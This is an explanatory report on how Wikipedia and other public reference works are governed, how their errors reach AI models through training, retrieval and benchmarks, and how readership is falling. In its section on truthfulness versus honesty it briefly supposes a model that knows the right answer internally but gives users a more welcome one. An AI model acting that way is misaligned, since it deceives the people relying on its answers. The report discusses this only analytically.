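# Governing the public reference works that AI models rely on for truthful answers

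## The public reference works and the people who maintain them

A public reference work is a source that anyone can consult for facts. Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers have written since 2001, is the largest in history. Wikidata holds facts in a form that computers can read, Stack Overflow holds answers to programming questions, and arXiv holds scientific papers. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from copies of these works and often look things up in them before answering. A mistake in an article can therefore reach people who never read it. Developers also use these works to grade the models' answers.

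The people who correct mistakes in public reference works are nearly always unpaid. Governing a reference work means deciding who may change it, who checks the changes and what happens when people disagree. Volunteers worked out most of these arrangements long before chatbots existed. Generative AI now gives them more text to check, and many readers get their facts from a chatbot, so they never see the page that invites them to edit.

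### How a commons fails, and how it survives

Scholars call a work like Wikipedia a knowledge commons, meaning a body of knowledge that anyone may use and that a community maintains under its own rules. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, define a commons as a resource that a group shares and that is prone to social dilemmas, in which people who each act sensibly for themselves leave everyone worse off. Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg (2018), in *Knowledge Commons*, reserve the term for the community's way of governing the resource. Their usage is a helpful corrective because a copy of Wikipedia on a hard disk is still knowledge, even though nobody maintains it.

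In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) set out the classic worry about commons, using the example of a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps everything it sells for, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing. If there are a hundred of them, each bears about a hundredth. Every herdsman therefore gains by adding another animal, and they keep adding them until the grass is gone. Hardin saw two solutions: private property, or what he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking meters.

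Knowledge escapes this trap because reading an article doesn't use it up. But Hardin also applied his argument to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner pays the full cost of cleaning the waste but bears only a share of the harm from dumping it. Much the same applies to an encyclopedia. Someone who pastes in an unchecked paragraph saves an afternoon in the library but leaves the checking to others, and readers who see the paragraph before then may be misled. Text is plentiful, but time from people able and willing to check it is scarce.

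Hardin's herdsmen never make agreements with each other. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied real farmers, fishers and foresters, and found many commons that had lasted for generations. In laboratory experiments with Roy Gardner and James Walker, she also gave groups of eight people tokens to invest either at a fixed return or in a shared resource whose return fell as the group overused it. Standard theory predicted that each group would put 64 tokens into the shared resource, although 36 would have earned them far more. Groups that could not communicate did even worse than predicted. Groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the best possible return, after subtracting the fines.

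Ostrom looked for the particular rules that made commons last but had to give up because the rules varied too much from place to place. She found more general features that lasting commons shared, and called them design principles. Lasting commons have clear boundaries around both the resource and the people entitled to use it. Those people can take part in changing the rules. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders, and there is somewhere quick and cheap to settle disputes. When Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than a hundred studies of the principles, two-thirds supported them. Some of the dissenting researchers thought that successful commons were more flexible than the list implies.

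Wikipedia fits most of the list but not the first item, a clear boundary, because anyone may read it and nearly anyone may edit it. The law professor Yochai Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that a commons open to the whole world is usually harder to monitor than one with a defined membership, but he thought such projects could still thrive. He wanted to explain how volunteers, most of them with neither a boss nor a wage, had built software that competed with the products of the largest companies. He called the method commons-based peer production and argued that the total size of a job does not limit it. Its success depends on whether people can split the job into independent pieces, whether the pieces are small enough for someone to do one on a whim, and how easily the pieces can be put together.

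Benkler called the last step integration. It includes combining the pieces and quality control, which he described as defending the project against "incompetent or malicious contributions". Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, places peer review in science and a software project's decision to merge code at this same step, where contributions are accepted or rejected.

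The whole scheme works only if integration takes little effort or can itself be split into small volunteer tasks. Benkler thought it quite possibly did take little effort, especially with help from software. That was a fair guess in 2002, when even a bad paragraph took someone time to write. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, describe how contributors can now produce text faster than a community can review it, and how fluent prose and a tidy structure have become weak signs of care.

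### Four works and their keepers

The works differ a good deal in who does the checking, and in what checking means.

| Work | What it holds | Approximate size | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles in over 300 languages | 68 million articles, over 7 million of them in English | Volunteer editors, after publication |
| Wikidata | Short structured statements, such as "Paris, capital of, France" | More than 100 million items | Volunteer editors and their bots, after publication |
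| Stack Overflow | Programming questions and answers | More than 20 million questions | Users, by voting and editing, with elected moderators |
| arXiv | Research papers, many of them not yet through peer review | More than 2.5 million papers | Volunteer moderators, before publication, for topic and basic scholarly standards |

An arXiv moderator can reject a paper but cannot correct it, because it belongs to its authors. On Stack Overflow, votes move the best answer up the page, but wrong answers may remain below it. Wikipedia and Wikidata are the only two of the four where strangers rewrite one another's sentences until a single version remains. This makes Wikipedia the most useful of the four for supplying a model with a single answer, but it also gives Wikipedia's volunteers the most work.

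### Who decides what on Wikipedia

Editors, meaning anyone who writes or checks articles, do nearly all the work. The English edition has seven million articles and roughly 40,000 editors who make at least five edits a month, or about 175 articles per editor. But Song and colleagues note that a small core of very active editors does a disproportionate share of the writing and upkeep.

Administrators are editors whom other editors have trusted with extra tools. The English edition has 818. They can delete pages, lock them against editing and block accounts, but they have no special say over an article's content. Bots are programs that editors write and run, mostly for repetitive work such as maintaining templates and undoing obvious vandalism. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that damaging edits stayed up far longer when the anti-vandalism bots were offline.

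The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit in San Francisco, owns Wikipedia's domain name, runs the servers, develops the software and raises the money. The foundation does not edit articles, according to Wikipedia's information page about it, apart from occasional "office actions", or interventions by its staff. National chapters are separate nonprofits that support editors in their own countries. They have no authority over articles either, but the German chapter develops the software behind Wikidata, and Wikimedia Korea backed a volunteer who built an AI translation tool for the Korean edition.

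Editors make the rules on the English Wikipedia, through a deliberately slow process. Under Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines, someone who wants a new rule drafts it, collects objections and then opens a "request for comment" to the whole community, which normally runs for at least a week and sometimes for a couple of months. An experienced editor who took no part in the discussion then decides whether there is consensus by weighing the arguments rather than by counting votes. Without consensus, the proposal fails. Most successful proposals describe what experienced editors already do.

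These rules apply only to the English edition. Editors of the Korean and German editions make their own, so Wikipedia has no single policy on AI or on many other subjects.

The Foundation retains the power to set the terms of use, to remove people and, in rare cases, to impose rules for copyright, legal or technical reasons. In September 2021, after investigating a group of editors in mainland China, it banned seven people from all its sites and revoked the administrative rights of twelve others. Four of the twelve were among the ten most active administrators on the Chinese Wikipedia.

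It has some reason to use such powers sparingly. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a forest-harvesting game with villagers in Colombia. In five villages, the players could talk to each other and faced no outside rule. In five others, they faced an official limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, and took more from the forest than the players who had only talked. Harvesting a forest differs from maintaining an encyclopedia, but the result suggests that we shouldn't expect a weakly enforced outside rule to work better than one the users have worked out among themselves.

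### What happens to an edit

With a few exceptions, nobody reviews a Wikipedia edit before it is published. The main exceptions are edits to contentious or often-vandalised pages, which administrators can restrict to established accounts. If someone changes a railway station's opening date from 1887 to 1878, the new date appears as soon as they save it. The software keeps both versions and records the time and the account responsible.

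A bot may check the edit within seconds. It would probably catch obscenities but miss two swapped digits. Catching the error is then up to volunteers who patrol the feed of recent changes and editors who have the article on their watchlists. One of them notices that the new date has no source. She can look for one, add a tag asking for a citation, or revert the edit, which restores 1887 with a click or two.

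If the first editor still believes in 1878, they are expected to argue for it with a source on the article's talk page, the discussion page that every article has. If they instead keep restoring the date, other editors will ask them to stop, then warn them, and eventually an administrator may block the account, temporarily or indefinitely. The Arbitration Committee, a panel that editors elect, takes the disruptive cases that nothing else has resolved. This process resembles what Ostrom described, because the users do the monitoring and the penalties begin with a polite message.

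How well Wikipedia's editors catch bad edits depends on the kind of edit. Researchers at IBM concluded in 2003 that editors usually repaired vandalism so fast that most readers would never see it. Vandals tend to lose because undoing an edit takes less effort than making one. Plausible falsehoods are harder to catch than obscenities, because the reader has to know the subject or be willing to check. In May 2005 an anonymous editor wrote in the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that he had once been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The claim was false, and it stood for about four months, until a friend of Seigenthaler's came across it.

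### What the checkers check for

Three core policies govern the content of Wikipedia articles. The neutral point of view policy requires editors to set out all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in fair proportion and without taking a side. The no original research policy bars them from adding their own findings or conclusions. The verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that a claim comes from a reliable published source, even if the editor is certain the claim is true.

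A statement can be verifiable without a footnote. Editors must cite a source for quotations and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, but they can write that Paris is the capital of France without citing one, because sources plainly exist and nobody will object.

Wikipedia's policies tie it to the published record, so a claim can be verifiable and still be false, which affects any AI model that learns from Wikipedia. If every published history of a railway gives the date 1887, Wikipedia will too. Someone who has the original ledger cannot correct the article until a reliable source publishes what the ledger shows. But the policies also let an editor who knows nothing about railways judge the dispute, and a volunteer workforce of amateurs could hardly function without that.

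Wikipedia's text carries a share-alike licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0. Anyone may copy or adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit the source, link to the licence and indicate any changes. If they publish an adaptation, they must release it on the same or compatible terms. Benkler explained that a similar licence in free software is meant to stop one person from taking the common work, improving it and shutting everyone else out. Copyright protects wording but not facts, and it is disputed whether the licence binds a company that trains a model on the text. Wikidata's editors avoided this question by releasing its data with no conditions.

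### How accurate the result is

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy dates from 2005, when the journal *Nature* sent experts paired entries on 42 scientific topics from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. The experts found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. *Nature* reported that Wikipedia came close to Britannica. Britannica's publishers replied that a third more errors is not close, and that *Nature* had in places sent reviewers excerpts or combined texts instead of whole articles. *Nature* admitted combining texts but stood by its conclusion.

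Other comparisons from those years had similar results. The German computer magazine *c't* examined articles on 56 search terms in 2007 and found no more errors in Wikipedia than in three commercial encyclopedias. The historian Roy Rosenzweig checked 25 Wikipedia biographies of Americans in 2006 and found the names, dates and events surprisingly accurate, but the judgment about what mattered rather poor.

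These samples are small and mostly cover topics that any encyclopedia would include. Wikipedia now has several times as many articles, a great many of them short and seldom read. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities, has called Wikipedia on the whole the most accurate form of information that humans have made, but says its short articles can be "total garbage". An average error rate hides that variation. A much-edited article on a scientific topic is probably about as good as a professional one, but the old studies give little basis for judging the biography of a minor politician in one of the smaller language editions.

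### How an error gets from an article into an answer

A model can get a fact from Wikipedia in two ways. One is pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the developer collects an enormous amount of text and has the model predict what comes next in it. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. A model that gets good at continuing sentences about railway stations has, in effect, absorbed a lot of opening dates. But it stores them as patterns spread across those numbers, with no reliable record of which page supplied which date. The developer also trains it on a copy of Wikipedia made on a certain day, so if an editor fixes an article the day after, the model keeps the old date until somebody trains it again.

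The other route is retrieval. When a user asks a question, software searches the web or a stored collection for passages that look relevant and gives them to the model with the question. The answer can then reflect the current version of the article and link to it. It can still be wrong, because the search may fetch the wrong page or an outdated copy, or the model may misread the right page. Chatbots commonly use both routes in the same answer.

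A model's truthfulness is how far its statements match the facts, while its honesty is how far they match what the model itself represents as true. Suppose a model trained on a July 2005 copy of Wikipedia is asked about John Seigenthaler and reports that he was once a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations. The statement is false, so the model is not being truthful, but it may well be honest, because nothing it learned contradicted the claim. A model would be dishonest if it represented the right answer internally but gave the user a more welcome one.

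The two failures need different repairs. Developers can work on dishonesty by changing how they train the model, but honesty training would not have removed the sentence about Seigenthaler. The problem is also hard to measure, because a tester has to compare the answer with some record of the facts, and a tester who used the same July 2005 copy would have marked the answer correct.

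## Tracing how models' answers depend on reference works

Besides pretraining and retrieval, models can depend on a reference work through testing, as the case of the tester with the outdated copy suggests. Developers compare versions of a model by their test scores. If the answer key comes from Wikipedia, a version that repeats Wikipedia's mistakes will score better on those questions than one that gets the facts right.

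Each route requires different evidence. To show that a model learned something in pretraining, an investigator needs the developer's list of training texts or, better, an experiment that removes some of them. To show that a model retrieved something, the investigator can start with the links under its answer. To show that a test draws on a reference work, the investigator has to find out where the test's own answers came from.

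### Wikipedia's share of the training text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, and it is still a good introduction to the arithmetic of training data. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from five collections.

| Collection | Size in tokens | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
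| Filtered web pages (Common Crawl) | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Web pages that people had linked to (WebText2) | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books, first collection | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books, second collection | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

One pass means going through a whole collection once. The number of passes is the number of training tokens drawn from a collection divided by the collection's size. Wikipedia supplied 3% of the 300 billion training tokens, or 9 billion, and contains 3 billion tokens, which gives 3 passes. OpenAI's figure is 3.4. The difference is probably due to rounding, since a share of 3.4% would also appear as 3%.

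Wikipedia supplied only about 0.6% of the text in the five collections, so OpenAI gave it roughly five times its proportional weight, accepting some risk that the model would learn the wording too closely in exchange for better text. OpenAI also filtered the web pages by how closely they resembled collections it considered good. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper for the Swiss Wikimedia chapter, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) note that AI developers have used Wikipedia for this kind of comparison as well as for training. Wikipedia can therefore affect which other pages a model learns from.

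The percentage alone is a poor guide to Wikipedia's importance, because training runs have grown much faster than Wikipedia has. Meta reported training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The same 9 billion Wikipedia tokens would be only 0.06% of that, but the model would still go through each article three times. The number of passes is therefore a better figure to ask for. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate how often to repeat a small, fact-rich collection within a much larger body of web text.

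Some developers of open models still publish these figures. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) lists the sources for the last phase of training a model called Comma, when the adjustments to the model's internal numbers shrink towards zero. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, supplied 15% of the 37.7 billion tokens in that phase, and arXiv papers supplied 6.5%. Commercial developers disclose much less. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, describes the models' pretraining sources as inaccessible. Outsiders can only infer how heavily the developers of those products used Wikipedia.

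### From training documents to remembered facts

Even a complete account of a model's training data wouldn't show that a particular answer came from a particular text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) instead counted relevant documents. For the question of which city Dante was born in, their software searched the training text for documents that mention both Dante and Florence, on the theory that a model could have learned the answer from those. They did this for thousands of trivia questions and compared the counts with how often models answered correctly. The largest BLOOM model got about 25% right when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

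The count is rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. On a second set of questions, people who could see the background text did best on the facts with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models, which suggests that the models' trouble with rare facts isn't simply because those facts are harder.

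Kandpal and colleagues then twice trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For the second run, they removed every document relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had mostly got them wrong. This is good evidence that the documents cause the correct answers.

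It also complicates the case for Wikipedia's importance. A Wikipedia article is only one document, so deleting it would probably make little difference if 10,000 pages mention the same fact. If only three do, the model may never have learned the fact. An article counts for more than one document partly because developers repeat Wikipedia in training data and other websites copy it. The researchers also found that facts common in Wikipedia tend to be common in the other four collections they examined, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Document counts therefore can't separate Wikipedia's influence from that of the rest of the web.

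Models learn more rare facts as they get larger, but the improvement is slow. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts without looking anything up. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the research since then and concludes that larger scale has raised average performance, but failures on rare facts persist.

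Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem of overlapping sources by inventing people. Each had details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which a model could have learned only from the researchers' text. They counted an exposure whenever a fact appeared in training, in whatever wording. Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit after 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

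If a model doesn't know when a small railway station opened, the reason is therefore probably that it saw the date too few times in training, not that it lacked storage space. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might show a model the capital of the United States 1,000 times. The station's opening date might appear once or twice, so in three passes the model would see it only three to six times.

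Their next experiment mixed the biographies with junk, seven parts junk to one part useful text. For facts the model saw 100 times, the amount of useful knowledge it retained fell by a factor of 20. For facts it saw 1,000 times, the amount fell by a factor of only 1.3. The researchers then put the same marker before every useful passage, much as a developer might add "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph. This cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold, although nothing in the training identified the marker as a sign of quality.

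The experiment shows that a label can help a model retain the text that follows it. It doesn't show that models learn to disbelieve unreliable websites, because the junk text was useless rather than false. A Wikipedia label would presumably help a model retain Wikipedia's mistakes too.

### What chatbots look up

Chatbots differ widely in how often they search the web. When Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Searches became more common over time in the real conversations the team collected from 613 users.

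Several groups of researchers have counted the sources chatbots cite when they search the web. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11,000 real Google queries. GPT-4o-mini with web search cited Wikipedia for 49% of them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited it for 28%, although Google produced an overview for only 57.8% of the queries. Wikipedia was the most cited site in both by a wide margin.

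Those percentages are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The queries come from Natural Questions, a collection Google assembled around 2018 using only queries for which a Wikipedia page ranked among the top five results. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Wikipedia was again the most cited individual site, but it received only 3.6% of all citations.

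The two results are closer than they look, because Huang and colleagues counted answers while Allaham and Diakopoulos counted links. The four chatbots averaged between 7 and 15 links per answer, so 3.6% of links comes to roughly one Wikipedia link for every three answers.

A single figure for how much AI cites Wikipedia wouldn't mean very much, because the subject and the product both make a difference. For mental health questions, *Sources of Truth* (2026) reports an average of 44.2 links per answer about medication and 9.7 per answer about crisis resources, so a single Wikipedia link would be a far smaller share of the citations in an answer about medication. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that users had shared, Wikipedia was Perplexity's top source, with 2,919 citations, while Grok cited Wikipedia 12,507 times and the social network X 40,624 times.

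Chatbots cite Wikipedia even for news, where one might expect an encyclopedia to matter least. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 questions in six languages about that day's BBC stories. English Wikipedia was the most cited source both overall and for questions in Hindi, where it ranked ahead of every Hindi-language outlet.

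That reliance on English pages can produce wrong answers. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but chatbots answered from English-language pages that gave 10–12%. The English figure may be correct for a different year or definition, but it wasn't the one the question asked about.

Citation counts also miss many of the sources that chatbots use. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and checked each against the pages that the chatbot had retrieved. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. Measuring how much an answer relies on Wikipedia therefore requires the full list of retrieved pages, which users don't normally see.

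Huang and colleagues found that Wikipedia also influences the wording of an answer more than its place in the list of links suggests. They estimated how much of each answer each cited source supported. Wikipedia scored 2.6 percentage points above the average source in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 5.4 points above in Google's. Part of this difference may come from the method, which favours long documents, as many Wikipedia articles are.

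Researchers can switch search off to test its effect on accuracy directly, rather than counting links. In the February news test, the chatbots' accuracy on the American and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points without search. Amani and colleagues asked for less topical information and saw smaller, mixed effects. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat had chosen to search, it scored 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy with search and 2.81 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41). An AI model did the scoring, so small differences deserve some caution.

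Switching off search removes the whole web, so a more precise test would be to block only Wikipedia and the sites that copy it, and ask the same questions again. The chatbot would need Wikipedia for any facts it then got wrong or found only on pages that had taken them from Wikipedia. If it found the same facts in independent sources, it would be relying on Wikipedia only for convenience.

### Tests that use Wikipedia as the answer key

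Researchers were testing software against Wikipedia before chatbots were popular. For FEVER, released in 2018, annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A system had to decide whether Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it or did neither. FActScore, from 2023, splits a model-written biography into single facts and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports, so a true fact that Wikipedia leaves out lowers the score.

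Newer tests still rely on Wikipedia. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from 2024, lists Wikipedia among the sources for most of its answers. Google DeepMind's FACTS tests, from December 2025, include trivia that a model must answer from memory, and the company chose questions that Wikipedia can answer. Tests can use other sources, such as the BBC stories in the February news test. Amani and colleagues also checked whether retrieved pages supported a claim, which doesn't require an answer key. But if the chatbot copied a mistake from a Wikipedia article, the claim will still pass that check because the article supports it.

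Using Wikipedia for both training and testing creates a further difficulty, because a model can do well on a test by remembering the page it was drawn from. OpenAI dropped four Wikipedia-based tests of GPT-3's ability to predict text because the training data already contained all of their material. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an open English-French model whose developers deliberately put the test questions of popular benchmarks into one of their training mixes. A high score on a Wikipedia-based test may therefore show only that the model has learned Wikipedia's content, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that the model is truthful.

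Outsiders can investigate this route more easily than pretraining, because test makers usually publish their questions and describe their sources. The useful details are which works supplied the answers, the date of the copy used, and whether anyone corrects the answer key. A researcher can then check a sample of the answers against independent sources and count how many models lost points for correct answers.

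### How long one false date would last

Suppose an editor changes the station's opening date from the correct 1887 to 1878, and nobody notices for four months, which is how long false claims stayed in John Seigenthaler's Wikipedia biography.

A chatbot that retrieves the article could repeat 1878 on the first day. Once an editor restores 1887, the error lasts only until the search service refreshes its copy of the page, which probably takes days or weeks. But if a local newspaper or travel site has copied the wrong date in the meantime, the chatbot may keep finding it there.

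In pretraining, the error matters only if a developer copies Wikipedia during those four months. Even then, the model may not learn the wrong date from a few passes over one obscure article, though copies on other websites could provide enough repetition. If the model does learn it, the error can last until the developer retrains or retires the model. Huang and colleagues were still testing GPT-4o-mini for a March 2026 paper, although OpenAI had released it in July 2024 with training text that ended in October 2023. A mistake that editors fixed in November 2023 could therefore still have appeared in its answers more than two years later.

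The error could last longest in a test. Kandpal and colleagues describe a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia as a standard one for evaluating question-answering systems. If a copy like that gives the year as 1878 and a test maker uses it for the answer key, a model that correctly answers 1887 loses a point until researchers correct the test or stop using it. One bad answer among thousands hardly changes a score, but a mistake across a whole class of articles, such as when an editor imports a table of dates wrongly, would change it more.

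### Whether other data could replace Wikipedia

Some would object that models' dependence on reference works is temporary. Developers can now train on text written by other models, license archives from publishers, and pay experts to write questions and answers. *Gaperon* cut the share of web pages in one of its mixes and replaced it with educational code, mathematical text and a synthetic collection called Cosmopedia. In the last phase of Comma's training, open-access books supplied 16% of the text and a collection of research papers 12%. A model doesn't need Wikipedia to learn programming or algebra, and it could learn fluent English from almost any source.

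Facts about the world are different, because synthetic text has to get them from somewhere. In one version of their experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li had an AI model write 40 versions of each invented person's biography, so a model trained on 25 passes through the text was exposed to each fact 1,000 times. Rewriting like this could help a model retain Wikipedia's facts, but all 40 versions take the birth date from the same original record. Likewise, a date in a synthetic history of railways can come from an existing source or be a guess. Training many generations of models on such guesses risks model collapse, the gradual loss of accuracy and variety.

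Licensed archives and experts are more plausible substitutes. A newspaper archive may well contain the report of the station's opening, and that report would be a better source than the article. But archives cover only what their publishers chose to publish, and paying experts to cover the subjects of seven million English articles and keep that coverage up to date would amount to building another encyclopedia.

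Even if developers replaced Wikipedia in pretraining, models could still depend on it through the other two routes. In 2026, chatbots still cited it heavily and the makers of new tests still drew on it. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that machines account for about 35% of Wikipedia's traffic, and they attribute the growth in machine traffic both to companies collecting training data and to AI systems looking things up for users. The figure also includes ordinary search engines, so it doesn't measure AI companies' demand, but it suggests that Wikipedia is still needed.

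A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes Wikipedia and its copies, and compare their answers on obscure subjects. Kandpal and colleagues ran a similar retraining experiment, but they removed all the relevant documents, whatever their source. A large AI company could run the Wikipedia-only test on a small model at modest cost. If the model without Wikipedia did just as well on minor politicians and railway stations, the objection would be right about pretraining, though the citations would still need explaining.

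## Measuring whether readers and volunteers are leaving

Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot has less reason to visit the Wikipedia article behind it. Many people who work on Wikipedia fear that with fewer visits, fewer readers would start editing when they notice a mistake, and fewer would see the donation banners. With fewer new editors and less money, checking would slow down, and more mistakes would reach the models' answers. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Christophe Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, adds that readers also motivate existing editors, who like to see people use their work. He thinks Wikipedia has perhaps two years to adapt.

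There is good evidence that readers are leaving. The evidence for the later links in the chain is much weaker.

### Telling readers from machines

The Foundation's servers record each request for a page, but not whether a person made it. Search engines' crawlers usually identify themselves, so they are easy to leave out of the count. Other programs send the same signals as an ordinary browser, and the Foundation has to recognise them by their behaviour. Tarkowski and Valdelli estimate that these programs accounted for 4.5 billion page views in September 2025, a fifth of all page views that month.

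Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center analysis with the same title as Henner's essay, added their own filter by excluding any page that got less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, because human readers normally use a mix of phones and computers. They also excluded the article on Cleopatra because its view count had risen when Google's voice assistant used her name in an example query.

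Better bot filters can make it look as if readers have left. Suppose a site records 100 million human views in each of two years, but 5 million of them each year come from disguised bots. If the site's owner applies a better filter only to the second year, that year's count drops to 95 million, although people made 95 million views in both years.

Something like this may have affected the Foundation's best-known figure, a fall of about 8% in human page views. Around May 2025 its staff noticed a surge of apparently human traffic, mostly from Brazil. They improved their filter, applied it to the data for March to August, and found that much of the surge came from bots built to avoid detection. In October Marshall Miller of the Foundation reported the 8% fall, which compares the corrected data with the same months of 2024. If the 2024 figures still contained some bots of the same kind, the true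 fall was smaller. Henner suspects instead that undetected bots are hiding an even larger loss of readers.

Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human page views in the first five months of 2026 were on average 11.7% lower than a year earlier. This drop is harder to explain away than the earlier figures, because the stricter filter should have applied to both years' counts from March onwards. The count for May 2026 was 12.4 billion, the lowest for any month since these records began in 2015.

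Henner thinks the decline started long before chatbots, as younger people came to prefer scrolling to reading articles, and he calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". By his count, annual page views on Wikipedia and its sister sites fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users rose from 3.3 billion to 6 billion. But if views fell 8% from 2024 to 2025, the 2024 total was about 192 billion, close to the 2016 total. The two counts may not cover exactly the same sites, but they suggest that Wikipedia had been failing to attract new internet users for years, and that most of the fall in views came in 2025.

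### The visits that search engines no longer send

Most of the missing readers used to arrive through search engines. Citing a talk at a Wikipedia conference in October 2025, Tarkowski and Valdelli report that search engines' share of human traffic fell from 48% in 2022 to 36% in 2025. They add that a 22% drop in visits from Google accounts for nearly all of the fall in human traffic.

Those figures don't fit together well. If Wikipedia had 100 visits in 2022, 48 of them from search, and search visits then fell by 22% while nothing else changed, 37 of the remaining 89 visits would come from search, or 42%. To bring the share down to 36%, search visits would have to fall by 39%, or visits from elsewhere would have to grow. The two numbers probably come from different counts, so the change in share is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

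An outside estimate also shows a decline. DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, which uses data from the web-traffic company Similarweb, found that Wikipedia had lost more than 1.1 billion visits a month over three years. According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, this analysis attributes 96% of the loss to search.

None of this proves that AI caused the loss. Google has shown facts from Wikipedia in boxes beside its results since 2012, and people may be searching less. To isolate the effect of AI summaries, researchers need to estimate how many visits Wikipedia would have received without them.

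### Comparing the same article in two languages

Economists often make such estimates using difference-in-differences. Suppose the English article on a composer gets 1,000 visits a month from search before Google introduces AI summaries in the United States, and 900 afterwards. Over the same months, visits to the German article, whose readers mostly don't see the summaries, drop from 200 to 190, or 5%. Economists would assume that the English article would also have lost 5% without the summaries, leaving it with 950 visits. It had 900, about 5% fewer, and they would attribute that remaining loss to the summaries.

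The result is reliable only if the two articles would otherwise have followed the same trend. If German schools had assigned an essay on the composer that spring, for example, the German article would be a poor guide to how the English one would have changed.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, applied the method to AI Overviews, which Google made a standard part of American search in May 2024. In the revised version of their paper, they matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and about 531,000 with their French versions, and tracked visits from search engines for 13 months. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. They also repeated the analysis as if the summaries had arrived in March 2024, two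 months early, and found no significant effect, as one would expect if the summaries caused the decline.

An earlier version of the paper, dated April 2026, gave a much larger fall of 15% in all page views. It compared English articles with their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions, and it subtracted numbers of views instead of comparing percentages. In the composer example, the English article lost 100 visits and the German one lost 10. Subtracting gives a loss of 90 visits, or 9%, while comparing percentages gave 5%. Because English articles have many more readers, they will nearly always lose more views in a general decline.

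In the April version, average daily views per English article fell by 17%, from 1,458 to 1,216, while views per article in the other four languages combined fell by about 14%. Comparing those percentages gives an effect of roughly 4%, so more of the 15% came from the arithmetic than from AI summaries.

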